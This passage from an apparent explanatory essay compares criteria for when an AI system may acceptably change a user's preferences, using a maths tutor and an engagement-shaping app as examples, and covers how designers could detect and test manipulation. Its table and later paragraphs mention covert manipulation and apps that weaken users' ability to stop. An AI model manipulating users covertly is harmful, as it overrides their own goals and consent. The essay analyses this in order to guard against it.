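The five constraints can also conflict. Without lessons, Maya may fail her exam and regret it, which would violate the endorsement constraint, but lessons may exceed the influence budget. If both happen, no policy is admissible, and the designer has to loosen one of the constraints. ParetoUD never has this problem, because inaction always meets the condition of unambiguous desirability.

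Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch. They leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, regret and distance, which baseline to use and where to set each limit. Their formulas make it easier to see which choices the designer has to make, and those choices almost entirely determine whether the system protects Bob or helps Maya.

### What the designer has to measure

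| Criterion | What the designer has to measure | Maya's tutor | Bob's app, if he starts natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoUD | How every reachable self would rate each policy and inaction | Allowed if present Maya prefers lessons to nothing | Only inaction allowed |
| Meta-preferences | Which changes the person wants, and whether the system shaped those wishes | Allowed if she wants to enjoy maths | Forbidden by his original wishes, approved by his later ones |
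| Legitimate change | Whether the person directs the change and can stop it | Allowed if she can give up the lessons | Unclear |
| Incentive, intent and covertness | The training reward, how the system pursues it and what the person knows | Forbidden if she doesn't know its methods | Forbidden if it is covert and counts as intentional |
| Constructive Alignment | Layers of preference, beliefs, later regret and distance from a baseline | Depends on the baseline and limits | Forbidden if the videos are false, otherwise depends on the baseline and limits |

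Some of these quantities are much easier to obtain than others. Developers know what they reward during training, though it can be hard to predict which behaviour a reward will favour. Developers can also ask users what they think a system is doing and compare the answers with what it does. But ParetoUD needs ratings from selves who don't exist yet. For Maya, the nearest substitute is to ask former students who came to enjoy maths, which assumes that she would turn out like them.

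Detecting influence is also easier than determining whether it is acceptable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures the effects of manipulation by the change in a person's beliefs during a conversation, but a tutor would change beliefs too. *Responsible Personalisation* argues that evaluators have to judge any influence they detect against the user's own goals and the designer's objectives.

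Ammann's condition may be the most practical to test directly. A company could ask a random sample of users whether they wanted to use its app less, give those who said yes a simple way to cut back, and see how many succeeded. Repeating the question over several months would also show whether heavy users were losing the ability to stop or only the desire to stop.
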